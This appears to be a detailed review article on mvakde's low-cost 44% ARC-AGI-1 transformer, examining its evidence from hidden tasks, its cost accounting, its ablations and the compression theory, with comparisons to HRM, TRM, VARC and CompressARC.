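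mvakde originally expected the opposite. The chart in the December post placed the 27.5% model's public score among other systems' scores on hidden tasks. mvakde admitted that this was "shady" and called it a risky bet that the model would do even better on the hidden set, which would have been unprecedented for ARC-AGI-1. In the September discussion mvakde made a more modest claim: the model scores roughly on par with TRM on the private set, with far less computing.

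mvakde gave no figure for this and didn't specify which version of the benchmark it referred to. If the claim rests on entries to the 2026 contest, it concerns ARC-AGI-2. TRM's published score on ARC-AGI-2 is 7.8%, which can be worked out from the comparison in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, and the 44% model's is 7%. Two models that both solve about one task in 13 could still differ considerably on the easier tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

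As of 25 November 2026, the 44% model also doesn't appear on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Researchers have to submit their work to be listed, so its absence isn't evidence against the model. ARC Prize itself runs only the tests on semi-private tasks. All other scores are self-reported, including TRM's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and a score of 40.3% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at a cost of $3, by a TRM variant called ARM. Listing mvakde's public score would publicize it but not verify it.

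An official test would be easy to arrange. When ARC Prize tested HRM, it required systems to be open source, cost less than $10,000 to run and finish within 12 hours. The 44% model is well within these limits. But a test on 100 tasks would be fairly imprecise. If the model's true rate is 44%, its score on 100 tasks of equal difficulty could easily fall anywhere between 34% and 54%. The test would reveal a drop to 15%, but it couldn't reliably detect whether tuning had added three or four points to the public score.

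### The Kaggle contest

The best evidence from hidden tasks is mvakde's ranking on Kaggle, which may reflect other work than the 44% model. In the September discussion, mvakde reported being tenth in the world on the private set on Kaggle, which hosts the ARC Prize contests, and recalled having been fourth at one point. The contest was still running, so mvakde declined to go into detail.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the contest uses only ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Standings during the contest are based on the semi-private set, and the final ranking is based on the private set. Tenth place in September was therefore a semi-private result, although mvakde called the set private. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes the limits on entries, which run on four Nvidia L4 GPUs for at most 12 hours and must attempt 240 hidden tasks in that time. mvakde estimated that a run of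 the 44% model would take slightly longer on that hardware than on the RTX 5090, which would leave most of the 12 hours unused.

The entry was probably a later and stronger version. In the discussion, mvakde said the model could be improved but wouldn't explain how during the contest, and reported reaching much higher scores with more computing. The 44% model scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, which would have been competitive a year earlier. An entry with 6.7% took fourth place in the 2025 contest, according to ARC Prize's list of winners. The field was much stronger in 2026. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes one system that rose from 26.81% to 44.03%.

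Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen eventually won with 91.25% on the private tasks, in a year when 8,466 teams entered the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters (weights), trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, which shows semi-private results.

This could be a descendant of mvakde's model. The description fits, and the size is plausible for an enlarged version of that model, which has an estimated 56 million weights. But Faisal doesn't name its maker or describe its design, and other entrants could have trained small models from scratch. The result still shows that a small model without pretraining can solve more than a third of a set of hidden tasks harder than those behind the 44%. This makes it less likely that such models succeed only on public tasks their makers have fitted them to, though the 44%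 model itself still has no hidden-set score.

### What 67 cents pays for

The 67 cents works out to about 45 cents an hour for 1.5 hours on a rented RTX 5090 graphics card. mvakde tells doubtful readers to look up the price on Vast.ai, a marketplace for renting computing hardware. Prices there change with supply and demand, so the running time is a more stable measure than the bill.

The 67 cents covers both training the model and using it to answer the 400 evaluation tasks, a total mvakde calls the lifetime compute cost. It leaves out the failed runs, the experiments with other optimisers and the eleven weeks of work between the two versions. Reported costs for other models normally leave out development too. The figure is best understood as the price of repeating the result with the finished code.

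The 67 cents is very low compared with the cost of similar models. ARC Prize's test of HRM on 100 tasks took 9 hours and 16 minutes and cost $148.50, about 220 times as much. Like the 67 cents, that amount covered both training and answering. Part of the difference comes from the hardware, which cost about $16 an hour for HRM's run.

For TRM, mvakde estimated a training time of at least three days on four H100 data-centre processors, or 288 processor-hours. The 44% model took 1.5 hours on one consumer card. In December mvakde calculated that even the first version, which cost $2 to train, was 333 times cheaper than TRM, which implies that TRM cost about $670. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists $252 for TRM's ARC-AGI-2 result. TRM therefore cost about 1,000 times as much as the 67-cent run by mvakde's estimate, and almost 400 times as much by the leaderboard's figure. The exact ratio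 is uncertain, but the 44% model is clearly hundreds of times cheaper than either of its closest rivals.

### Why cost per task misleads

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, and mvakde used the same measure in December. For the 44% model, 67 cents divided by 400 tasks is about 0.17 cents per task, or 0.38 cents per solved task. These are averages, and nobody could buy the solution to a single task at that price.

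The model learns all the tasks in a single run, so most of the cost doesn't belong to any particular task. If *F* is the cost of the work that all tasks share, *v* is the extra cost of each evaluation task and *n* is the number of evaluation tasks, then:

cost per task = *F*/*n* + *v*

The first term shrinks as *n* grows, even though the model hasn't become any more efficient. To solve a single new task, the program would still have to learn from the 400 public training tasks, because it starts from random weights. In the first version, training took about 72% of the total running time. If the same is true of the 44% model, training costs about 48 cents, and leaving out the other evaluation tasks would save roughly half of that. The single task would then cost about 24 cents, more than a hundred times the 0.17-cent figure.

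The comparison with HRM depends heavily on the choice of *n*. HRM's total cost was about 220 times that of the 44% model, but its cost per task, $1.48, was almost 900 times as high. The second ratio is four times the first only because ARC Prize tested HRM on 100 tasks and mvakde used 400. HRM trains on many shared tasks, so its total cost would probably not have quadrupled with 400 evaluation tasks.

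Large language models raise the opposite problem. One with frozen weights can solve one task at a time, so its cost per task is close to what a user would pay for a single solution. But that cost doesn't include pretraining, which is far more expensive than anything mvakde did. According to ARC Prize, the winning entry of 2025 cost 20 cents per task on ARC-AGI-2. The entry was a version of Qwen, a pretrained language model with four billion weights, and the 20 cents doesn't cover creating Qwen.

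Because of this difference, the comparison can be made to favor either side. mvakde argued that counting training as well as answering was generous to language models, and that ARC Prize itself had calculated a cost per task for TRM, which also learns all its tasks together. Both points are fair. A developer of language models could reply that pretraining happens once and serves many unrelated uses, whereas the 44% model can only solve these puzzles and needs a new training run for every new batch.

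In a third example, from 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used a language model to write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each task. ARC Prize lists his result as 43.0% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of $40,000. That is almost the same score as mvakde's at about 60,000 times the cost, even without counting the cost of pretraining the language model. However, Greenblatt's score comes from hidden tasks and mvakde's from public ones, and language models have become much cheaper since 2024.

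mvakde eventually conceded that the December chart had compared apples with oranges. For the 44% model, mvakde removed the language models from the charts, replaced cost per task with the total cost of training and answering, and compared the model only with HRM, TRM and CompressARC, all of which learn from the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs. The post also proposes that ARC Prize keep separate charts for systems with and without large pretraining costs. With these changes, the 67 cents has a clear meaning: it is the cost of solving 44% of one batch of 400 tasks, all available in advance, starting from nothing but public puzzles.

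### What more money would buy

One participant in the September discussion called the 67 cents misleading for another reason. The participant argued that readers might assume spending $100 would produce a far better model, when the approach would soon stop improving. Another asked what would happen if mvakde spent $67 instead of 67 cents.

mvakde answered that the relationship between computing and score feels logarithmic and eventually levels off, as it does for most models. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. Going from 67 cents to $67 would add two such steps, so the hundredth dollar would buy much less than the first. mvakde had already reached much higher scores by spending more and regarded 44% for 67 cents as a good place to stop. Larger runs would have brought problems with the stability of training, and mvakde couldn't afford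 enough of them to find good settings.

mvakde also considered the objection unfair, because almost every method levels off at some point. Reaching that point quickly is valuable in itself, on this view, since it often leads to a higher peak later. Cheap runs certainly make research easier: for the $148.50 that ARC Prize spent on one test of HRM, a researcher could train and test the 44% model about 220 times. Whether they also lead to higher peaks is harder to establish, and mvakde offered only this project and a contest in training small language models quickly as examples.

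Another participant observed that a single price doesn't imply any trend, which seems right. The two published versions don't show a trend either. The second cost a third as much as the first and scored 16.5 points more, but the improvement came from changes to the design and the data. To answer the question about $67, mvakde would have to publish the scores of one design at several budgets.

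## Experiments that remove parts of the method

Researchers run ablations to find out which parts of a system produce its score. They remove or replace one part and measure how much the score changes. mvakde published four ablations of the 44% model. Other researchers have run more thorough ones on HRM and TRM, which learn the same puzzles in a similar way.

### What happens without each part

The table compares the figures in mvakde's finished post with those in the March draft. The unmodified model scores 44%.

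| Change to the model | Finished post | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Train on each task separately | 20% | 24% |
| Use one-dimensional positions | 24% | 20% |
| Remove the task embedding | 24% | Left blank |
| Train on inputs as well as outputs | About 40% | "Pretty much the same" |
| Remove augmentation | No figure | Left blank |
| Remove the extra datasets | No figure | Left blank |

In one version, mvakde seems to have swapped the two figures that differ. It's also possible that the experiments changed, since mvakde wrote of removing the three-dimensional positions in the draft and of replacing them in the finished post.

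mvakde gives a single figure for each experiment, without repeated runs or error bars. That matters little for the three large drops. Each is at least 20 percentage points, or 80 tasks, and the standard error on such a difference is about 3.3 points. But the order of the three is uncertain, because 20% and 24% are only 16 tasks apart. The effect of training on inputs is just as uncertain. Two equally good models would differ by four points about a quarter of the time.

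In the draft, mvakde worried that the weakened versions might catch up if they trained for longer. The finished post partly addresses this with a chart, where the version without three-dimensional positions and the version without the task embedding both level off at about 25%. However, a curve can also level off because the program reduces the step size towards the end of a run. The weakened versions might also have done better with settings tuned for them, since mvakde had tuned the program for the complete model.

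The 24% without a task embedding is surprisingly high, because the network then has no label for which rule to apply. Many test inputs probably look distinctive enough to identify their task. If only one task has grids with a grey frame and three L-shaped objects, a network can learn to associate that appearance with that task's rule. It would still have to guess when an input contains only a single coloured cell. mvakde doesn't discuss this, but if this explanation is right, the model can recognise roughly a quarter of the evaluation tasks from their test inputs and solve them.

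The drop to 24% with one-dimensional positions probably comes more from mvakde's format than from the puzzles. HRM and TRM score above 40% with one-dimensional positions. They place every grid on a 30 by 30 canvas, so the cell above is always 30 tokens back, and they predict each output cell at the position of the matching input cell. mvakde's unpadded sequences lack that regularity, and the three-dimensional positions restore it.

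When mvakde trained a separate network on each task, the score fell from 44% to 20%. Each network could learn only from its task's few demonstration pairs and their altered copies. The drop suggests that the model gets more than half of its score from learning the tasks together. However, mvakde doesn't state how long each separate network trained, so part of the drop could come from a difference in training time.

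The last two rows are the most important gaps. mvakde writes that a "surprising" amount of performance survives without augmentation or synthetic data, but gives no numbers. A run without augmentation would show how much the model depends on the built-in human knowledge that mvakde most wants to remove, and one without the extra datasets would provide the missing check for duplicate tasks.

### The compression theory

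mvakde's original explanation for the 27.5% model was that it compressed its data better than other solvers did. The theory draws on the principle of minimum description length, which mvakde summarised in November 2025 as the idea that the best model describes the data, and itself, in the fewest bits. For a model *M* and data *D*, the quantity to minimise is:

total length = *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*)

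The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to describe the data using the model.

mvakde illustrates the principle with a string of a million zeros. Written out, it takes a million characters, but the rule "repeat 0 1,000,000 times" takes only 24. A small change to the rule, such as replacing "0" with "abcd", describes a different long string. A rule that compresses one piece of data can therefore apply to data it wasn't made for, which is what a solver needs when it meets a new test input.

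The theory involves prediction because a good predictor is also a good compressor. If a model gives a token probability *p*, an ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for it. This is the training loss in different units, so lowering the loss also shortens the description of the training data.

mvakde's argument for training on inputs concerns information that grids share. If *H* is the average number of bits needed to describe something, and *I* is the information that the inputs *X* and outputs *Y* have in common, then:

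*H*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Compressing the two together saves *I*(*X*; *Y*) bits. mvakde inferred that a network trained to predict both would be more likely to find the concepts behind them. CompressARC, an earlier system for these puzzles by Liao and Gu, worked this way. Their paper *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* presents it as evidence that lossless compression can produce intelligent behaviour by itself.

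However, mvakde's training minimises only the second term of the total length. The 28 million weights of the first version would take up about 56 megabytes at 16 bits each. The roughly 4,000 pairs of grids in the training set would fit into three megabytes without clever compression, even if every grid had the maximum size. Counted this way, the model is far longer than the data it is supposed to compress. A defender of the theory could count the short program that trains the network instead of the finished weights. The relevant measure would then be how well the network predicts each grid before training on it, which mvakde doesn't report.

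The 44% model provided a more direct test. In December mvakde had suggested that plain transformers had failed on ARC because nobody had trained them on the inputs, though a later note named the three-dimensional positions as another possible reason. If the first explanation were right, removing the inputs from the loss should have lowered the score considerably. Instead, the model scored 44% without the inputs in the loss and about 40% with them. The difference is too small to show that training on inputs lowers the score, but such training was probably not the main reason for the model's success.

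The losses that mvakde reports support the same conclusion. They were worse without input training, and according to the theory, a model that predicts the data better should also generalise better. This evidence is strong only if mvakde measured both losses on the same tokens, because an average that includes input tokens isn't comparable with one that leaves them out. The post doesn't specify which tokens were used.

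The ablations fit better with the theory's implication that a network should gain from compressing many related tasks together, since the score fell to 20% with separate training. But almost any account of machine learning would predict that more related examples help, so the result doesn't favour compression in particular. In the finished post, mvakde instead mostly credits good representations, meaning the three-dimensional positions and the task embedding. mvakde still expects training on inputs to be useful in other settings.

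### ARC Prize's experiments on HRM

In August 2025, before mvakde's project began, ARC Prize ran similar experiments on HRM. HRM has 27 million weights outside its embeddings, divided between a slow module meant for planning and a fast one meant for detail. The modules alternate several times, then produce a complete output grid and a score for whether to stop. If the model continues, an outer loop feeds its internal state back in and the modules run again, up to 16 times. During training, HRM calculates a loss after each pass through the outer loop, a technique called deep supervision.

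HRM's developers had attributed its performance to its brain-inspired hierarchy. To test this, ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. Without refinement, the two performed equally well. ARC Prize also varied the number of steps inside the modules, and the score fell with either more or fewer steps than HRM uses.

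The outer loop made a much larger difference. Letting HRM refine its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and going from one turn to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training rather than in answering. A model trained with up to 16 turns but limited to one when answering still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with a single turn.

ARC Prize then removed the 400 public training tasks and the 160 ConceptARC tasks, leaving only the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks. The score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that learning from other tasks has limited benefits and that HRM mostly memorises solutions to the tasks it is tested on.

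That conclusion seems too strong, because HRM could still learn things from one evaluation task that helped it solve another. ARC Prize acknowledged this and described a stricter experiment that would train a separate HRM on each task, but had no time to run it. It guessed that the result would be close to CompressARC's 21%. If so, about ten points of HRM's score would come from training on the evaluation tasks together and another ten from the additional tasks, for a total of half its score.

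mvakde later ran the equivalent experiment on the 44% model and got 20%. The agreement is striking, and it supports the view that learning tasks together accounts for about half of such a model's score. It doesn't confirm the guess about HRM, however. HRM is a different network, and the March draft gives 24% for the same experiment.

ARC Prize also tested HRM with fewer altered copies of each task. With 300 copies it did nearly as well as with 1,000, and with 30 it came within 4% of the best result. This makes it less surprising that mvakde could use far fewer copies than before and still raise the score. But using altered copies at all improved HRM's score significantly, which is evidence against mvakde's claim in November that such tricks are unnecessary.

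### Task identifiers in TRM

TRM replaces HRM's two modules with one small two-layer network. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) tested a trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had published. It counted one answer per test input, so its figures are lower than pass@2 scores. The complete system, which takes a vote over 1,000 copies of each test input, scored 40%. With only one unaltered copy of each input, the score fell to 29.25%.

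In another experiment, TRM solved no tasks when each task's identifier, which selects its embedding, was replaced with a blank or random one. TRM had trained with correct identifiers and had learned to rely on them, so a wrong one probably made it apply the wrong rule. mvakde reports 24% without a task embedding, but that chart appears to show a network that trained without embeddings from the start. Such a network has to learn to use whatever clues the grids contain.

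A related experiment tests the idea that the shared weights hold general operations and the embedding selects among them. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) took a TRM trained on ARC-AGI-1 and trained only new embeddings for ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The score stayed near zero. Training all the weights worked much better, and with this method a TRM that had first trained on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks reached 6.67% on hidden ones.

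McGovern's result suggests that the weights, not just the embeddings, have to learn a good deal about the particular tasks. If the weights already held every operation that the new tasks needed, training the embeddings alone should have been enough. The same may be true of the 44% model, but the evidence is indirect. The new tasks were much harder than the old ones, and TRM has a separate embedding for every altered version of a task, so each embedding had few examples to learn from.

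These embeddings take up most of the model. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) reports 448.7 million weights in TRM's embeddings and 6.8 million in its network. This supports mvakde's complaint that the usual description of TRM as a model with 7 million weights is misleading. The count doesn't show how much TRM memorises, but it makes it harder to credit TRM's score to the recursion in its small network.

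### The dispute over recursion

ARC Prize and mvakde draw opposite lessons from these small models. In its review of the year's results, ARC Prize (2025) called refinement loops the central theme of the year's progress and named TRM as an example. mvakde lists the belief that recursion is "the next big thing" among other researchers' mistakes and argues that the 44% model matches TRM's score without recursion.

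Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a refinement loop. ARC Prize defines it as a process that repeatedly turns one program into another, guided by feedback. It includes CompressARC, where the loop is the training of a network on a single task. The 44% model would also qualify, because its training repeatedly adjusts the weights that encode each task's solution. mvakde's narrower objection is to designs that run the same layers several times or feed a network's result back into it.

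In the March draft, mvakde argued that it is bad science to credit a feature for a system's performance unless the same performance is impossible without it. This standard is too strict. When ARC Prize removed the outer loop from HRM, the score halved, so the loop clearly contributes to HRM's score. The 44% model has a different design and reaches its score without an outer loop, so the loop can help HRM a great deal without being necessary for the task. By mvakde's standard, three-dimensional positions wouldn't explain the 44% model's score either, because TRM does equally well without them.

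mvakde's 44% model may get some of the loop's benefits in other ways. HRM and TRM predict all the cells of a grid at once, so without a loop no cell can depend on a finished prediction for another. mvakde's model can build on the cells it has already written, and it runs about 110 times in succession for a ten-by-ten output. Nobody has tested this interpretation on ARC, but one result from elsewhere is consistent with it. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba and Fanconi, 2026) converts a standard transformer step by step into a version of TRM that predicts one token at a time. It reports no reliable gain from the full TRM design on simple text-processing tasks with equal computation.

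A loop also increases the amount of computation, which could improve the score by itself. ARC Prize's comparison between HRM and a plain transformer doesn't rule this out, because the two had the same number of weights but HRM used more computation. The plain transformer also ran inside the outer loop, so its good result is evidence against the importance of the hierarchy, but not of the loop.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), who developed TRM, draws a similar distinction in *Less is More*, reading ARC Prize's data as showing that deep supervision raised HRM's score from 19% to 39%, while the recursion within each turn raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. TRM was an attempt to gain more from that recursion. The evidence that it succeeded comes mostly from Sudoku, where reducing the number of repetitions lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 73.7%. The paper has no equivalent experiment on ARC. Jolicoeur-Martineau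 suspects that recursion reduces overfitting but offers no theory of why it helps.

Once trained, TRM gains little on ARC from repeating its computation. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that it scored 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% after the fourth. As with HRM, the repetitions might still have mattered during training. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* also found that TRM doesn't need two separate internal states, though the improved design still repeats its computation.

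### Comparisons with equal computation

*Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to separating the effect of recursion from that of computation on ARC-AGI-1. It compared a plain 32-layer transformer with one that looped four layers eight times. Both apply 32 layers per pass, so they do the same amount of computation. With one answer per test input, the plain network scored 23.75% and the looped one 40%, although the plain network had eight times as many weights in its layers.

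This comparison is the best evidence that recursion helps on these puzzles, but it has two weaknesses. The calculation leaves out the outer loop of up to 16 turns, so if only the looped network used that loop, it did far more computation in total. The plain networks may also have trained badly. One with 16 layers of twice the width got nothing right at the first attempt, which suggests that the training settings didn't suit it.

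Differences in training and design can change a plain transformer's score by more than 20 points, which is more than the advantage that Gao and colleagues attribute to recursion. Their plain eight-layer network, which was as wide as their looped one, scored 8.5% with one attempt and 12.75% with ten. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer without loops that scored 30.75% with one attempt and 33.5% with two. mvakde's transformer, which also has eight layers, scored 44% with two attempts.

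In Shakhvalieva and colleagues' comparison, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, about 11 points more than the plain transformer. The gap was much larger on Sudoku (87.4% against 18.3%) and mazes (80% against 8%). Recursion seems to matter most when each step depends on a long chain of earlier ones, which many ARC-AGI-1 tasks may not require. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion, because TRM also uses more computation. By the researchers' formula, TRM with eight turns of the outer loop uses 42 times as much per answer as the plain network. The researchers also say they retrained HRM and TRM, but the ARC-AGI-1 scores they report for both models match the published ones to the decimal.

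Several looped networks score well above both TRM and the 44% model. Gao and colleagues' finished model scored 53.8% with a single attempt, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues' scored 59.5% with two. Shu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopViT*, report 65.8% for a looped image-processing transformer with 18 million weights, more than ensembles with 73 million weights had achieved. N8python, in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, reports 47.75% for another small plain transformer, with 50 million weights. The evidence supports mvakde's claim that a plain transformer can match TRM, but nobody has yet shown that one can match the best looped models. This may be because recursion is better, or because researchers have given looped models more computation and attention.

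Settling the question would require an experiment that varies only recursion. It could compare four versions of mvakde's program, all with the same data, positions, task embeddings and voting.

| | One loss per example | Result fed back, with a loss each time |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate layers | The 44% model | Outer loop only |
| Two layers, run four times | Inner recursion only | Both |

The experiments would need to separate the two kinds of looping, which often occur together. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) describes a careful test that builds every network from the same block, either by reusing it or by stacking independent copies. The paper notes that the test still doesn't separate recursion from deep supervision, because only the recursive network used deep supervision.

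Each version should get the same total computation, including training, and the same tuning effort. A version that feeds its result back would therefore process fewer examples. The versions that reuse two layers would also have about a quarter as many layer weights, so the experiment should include a wider looped network with the same number of weights.

Each version would also need several runs. Neri and colleagues trained the same modified HRM twice from different random starting points, and it predicted 60% of tokens correctly in one run and 42% in the other. Their training was too short for the models to solve complete tasks, so longer runs may vary less. They recommend deciding in advance which results would count for or against the hypothesis.

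If the 44% model scored as well as the other three versions at several levels of spending, mvakde would be right that recursion on ARC is just one way to use more computation. If the versions with an outer loop scored higher regardless of how their layers were arranged, the improvement would come from deep supervision. If the versions that reuse layers, including the wider one, consistently scored higher, that would support the case for recursion itself. At 67 cents a run, five runs of each of the four versions would cost about $13, and repeating them all with ten times the computation would cost another $134.

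## Other small models trained on the same puzzles

mvakde's comparison with CompressARC, HRM and TRM leaves out VARC, a vision transformer that also starts from random weights, learns from the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs, and scored ten points higher than the 44% model.

### Learning each puzzle alone

CompressARC uses the least data of any of these models. Liao and Gu start a new network of 76,000 weights for each task and train it on that task's grids alone, including the test input but not the test output. The network turns random noise into all the task's grids at once, and the missing test output is one of them. Training adjusts both the weights and the distribution of the noise to minimise:

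loss = (information carried by the noise) + (information needed to correct the known grids)

The first term measures how far the noise departs from a standard bell curve, and the second is the usual prediction loss. Liao and Gu reason that the shortest description of the known grids will probably fill in the unknown one correctly.

In one example, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 50 training steps the network reproduced the dividing lines. By step 200 it drew patches of colour that stopped at the lines, and by step 350 it had matched the right colour to each direction. At the end, only four of the noise's 18 parts still carried information. Those four held the positions of the lines and a table that paired each direction with a colour, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

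CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation tasks and 34.75% of the easier training tasks. It takes about 20 minutes per task, or 133 hours for all 400.

Liao and Gu designed CompressARC's layers so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a task changes the answer in the same way, and they added operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. They consulted the public training tasks while doing so, which means the design includes some knowledge of the puzzles. The loss also has no term for the network's 76,000 weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 152 kilobytes, far more than any task's grids, so the objection to mvakde's compression theory also applies to CompressARC.

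Liao and Gu also trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network without the special layers, on single tasks, and it solved only 0.75% of them. The layers do not seem essential, however, because two later transformers did as well without them. mvakde's transformer scored 20% when it learned each task separately. Hu, Cy and colleagues report 26.4% for VARC under similar conditions in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* Between a fifth and a quarter of the tasks therefore seem solvable from their own grids, with the help of augmentation or built-in symmetries.

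### Revising an answer

HRM and TRM learn all the tasks together and repeatedly revise a complete output grid. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, give HRM two internal states, which two four-layer transformers, F and G, update at different rates:

```
fast ← F(fast, slow, input)     twice
slow ← G(slow, fast)            once
```

HRM goes through this cycle twice in each turn and takes up to 16 turns, so its data pass through as many as 384 layers. A network that repeats one calculation often settles after a few steps, and further steps change almost nothing. HRM's two speeds are meant to prevent this, because each update of the slow state starts the fast calculation on a new problem.

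To save memory, HRM calculates its weight changes from only the last update of each state. This shortcut is mathematically justified if the states have settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that they probably haven't, because HRM uses the shortcut after only four updates. TRM instead calculates its weight changes from the whole last cycle, which raised its accuracy on Sudoku from 56.5% to 87.4%.

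TRM also has a simpler explanation of the two states. One is the current answer, and the other serves as working notes:

```
notes  ← F(input, answer, notes)     six times
answer ← F(answer, notes)            once
```

TRM uses a single two-layer network for both jobs. Only the first job includes the input grid, which distinguishes it from the second. TRM runs three cycles per turn for up to 16 turns, which amounts to up to 672 layers, counting repeats.

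Wang and colleagues report that HRM scored 40.3% on the public evaluation set, while ARC Prize gives the score as 41%. Wang and colleagues also tested a plain transformer of the same size, which scored 21% according to Jolicoeur-Martineau's table. Readers of these papers in 2025 had reason to think plain transformers were much worse at ARC than HRM.

Jolicoeur-Martineau kept TRM small because larger networks overfitted. Its Sudoku accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.5% when it had four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions to compensate. But on ARC, mvakde found that going from four layers to eight was one of the most valuable changes, and VARC's score rose from 47.0% to 54.5% when Hu and colleagues went from five layers to ten. Very small networks may have an advantage only in designs that reuse their layers, or only on Sudoku.

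ARM, a TRM variant by Marcel Siegert, changes the slower of TRM's two states. According to ARC Prize's community leaderboard, that state uses 32 learned vectors instead of TRM's one vector per cell. Siegert reported a score of 40.3% in June 2026, at a cost of $3.

ARM's 40.3% is likely to be comparable with the other scores, although the leaderboard labels it "Public Train". That label would literally mean the 400 training tasks, which are considerably easier, but it probably covers both public training and public evaluation tasks. TRM's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 has the same label, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper reports that score for the public evaluation set.

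### Treating grids as pictures

VARC treats each puzzle as a problem of turning one image into another. It enlarges the input grid by a random whole number, places it at a random position on a 64-by-64 canvas, and cuts the canvas into patches of two by two cells. An 18-million-weight transformer then predicts the colours of the entire output in one pass, without recursion. A learned task embedding indicates which rule to apply.

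Hu and colleagues added the parts of this design one at a time.

| Version of VARC | Score |
|---|---|
| One-dimensional positions | 26.8% |
| Two-dimensional positions, added to the tokens | 32.8% |
| Two-dimensional RoPE | 43.0% |
| Larger canvas with two-by-two patches | 45.4% |
| Random placement | 48.3% |
| Random enlargement | 54.5% |

The first three rows closely resemble mvakde's ablation, in which the score rose from 24% with one-dimensional RoPE to 44% with three-dimensional RoPE. In the finished VARC, however, switching back to one-dimensional RoPE lowered the score by only 3.5 points. The network may learn from random placement and enlargement much of what it would otherwise get from better position encoding.

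The 54.5% is an average over four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. mvakde doesn't give a standard deviation for the 44% model. Hu and colleagues reached 60.4% by combining the transformer with a U-Net and adapting each four times. They compare this with a reported average of 60.2% for people.

The attention mechanism isn't essential to such scores either. A U-Net with 17 million weights scored 47.5% on its own. Liao and Gu's 0.75% for a U-Net is therefore due more to the lack of other tasks to learn from than to the type of network.

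VARC's task embeddings also offer some support for mvakde's idea that an embedding can hold a rule. When Hu and colleagues plotted the 400 embeddings, neighbouring points often belonged to similar tasks. For instance, two tasks that combine grids by logical operations lay close together.

### Training first and adapting later

HRM, TRM and the 44% model learn everything in a single run, whereas VARC has two stages. It first learns the 400 public training tasks, and then a fresh copy of the trained network adapts to each evaluation task for about 70 seconds.

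Hu and colleagues tested two ways of adapting a network to the evaluation tasks, each with and without the first stage of training. With the first stage, adapting to each task separately scored 54.5%, and adapting one network to all the tasks together scored 44.8%. Without it, the scores were 26.4% and 29.1%, respectively. They suspect that long training on the evaluation tasks makes a network forget what it learned in the first stage.

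The networks that mvakde trained separately scored 20%, but they started from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show that adapting to one task at a time is worse. A version of mvakde's transformer that learned the training tasks first and then adapted to each new task separately might score above 44%, though it would probably cost more.

N8python also trained a plain transformer in two stages. The model has 50 million weights, uses the standard Qwen3 language model design, and has a vocabulary of 19 tokens. After training on 3 billion tokens, it solved 9% of the evaluation tasks with frozen weights. Test-time training and a vote over 128 altered copies raised the score to 47.75%.

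The 9% score is consistent with the 11% ceiling that Chollet and colleagues reported for frozen weights. A larger version with 440 million weights did hardly better, at 9.25%, although it had trained on only about a quarter as many tokens.

N8python also adapted three copies of the model independently and pooled their answers, which gave 51.5%. This appears to be a genuine score with two attempts per input, unlike mvakde's pooled 55%. If so, pooling three copies added almost four points.

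### The models side by side

The next table lists the single models. A dagger marks a cost that isn't comparable with the 67 cents, because it is in different units, covers other tasks or leaves out part of the work.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Weights change at test time? | Tasks learned | Public score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% model | About 56 million (estimate) | Public training tasks, evaluation demonstrations, possibly other puzzle sets | Yes, in the main run | Together | 44% | $0.67 |
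| CompressARC | 76,000 per task | The task's own grids, without the test output | Yes, from random weights | Singly | 20% | 133 hours† |
| HRM | 27 million, plus 449 million in embeddings | 960 tasks | Yes, in the main run | Together | 40.3% | $148.50 for 100 hidden tasks† |
| TRM | 7 million, plus 449 million in embeddings | 960 tasks | Yes, in the main run | Together | 44.6% | About 288 H100-hours† |
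| VARC | 18 million | 400 training tasks with generated examples, then each evaluation task | Yes, in a second stage | Together, then singly | 54.5% | About 8 hours for the second stage† |
| N8python's model | 50 million | Not given | Yes, in a second stage | Not given | 47.75% | Not given |
| ARM | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 40.3% (set unclear) | $3 |

The scores are not perfectly comparable. Jolicoeur-Martineau calculates accuracy over the 400 tasks' 419 test inputs, while N8python averages over tasks. This can make only a small difference, since few tasks have more than one test input.

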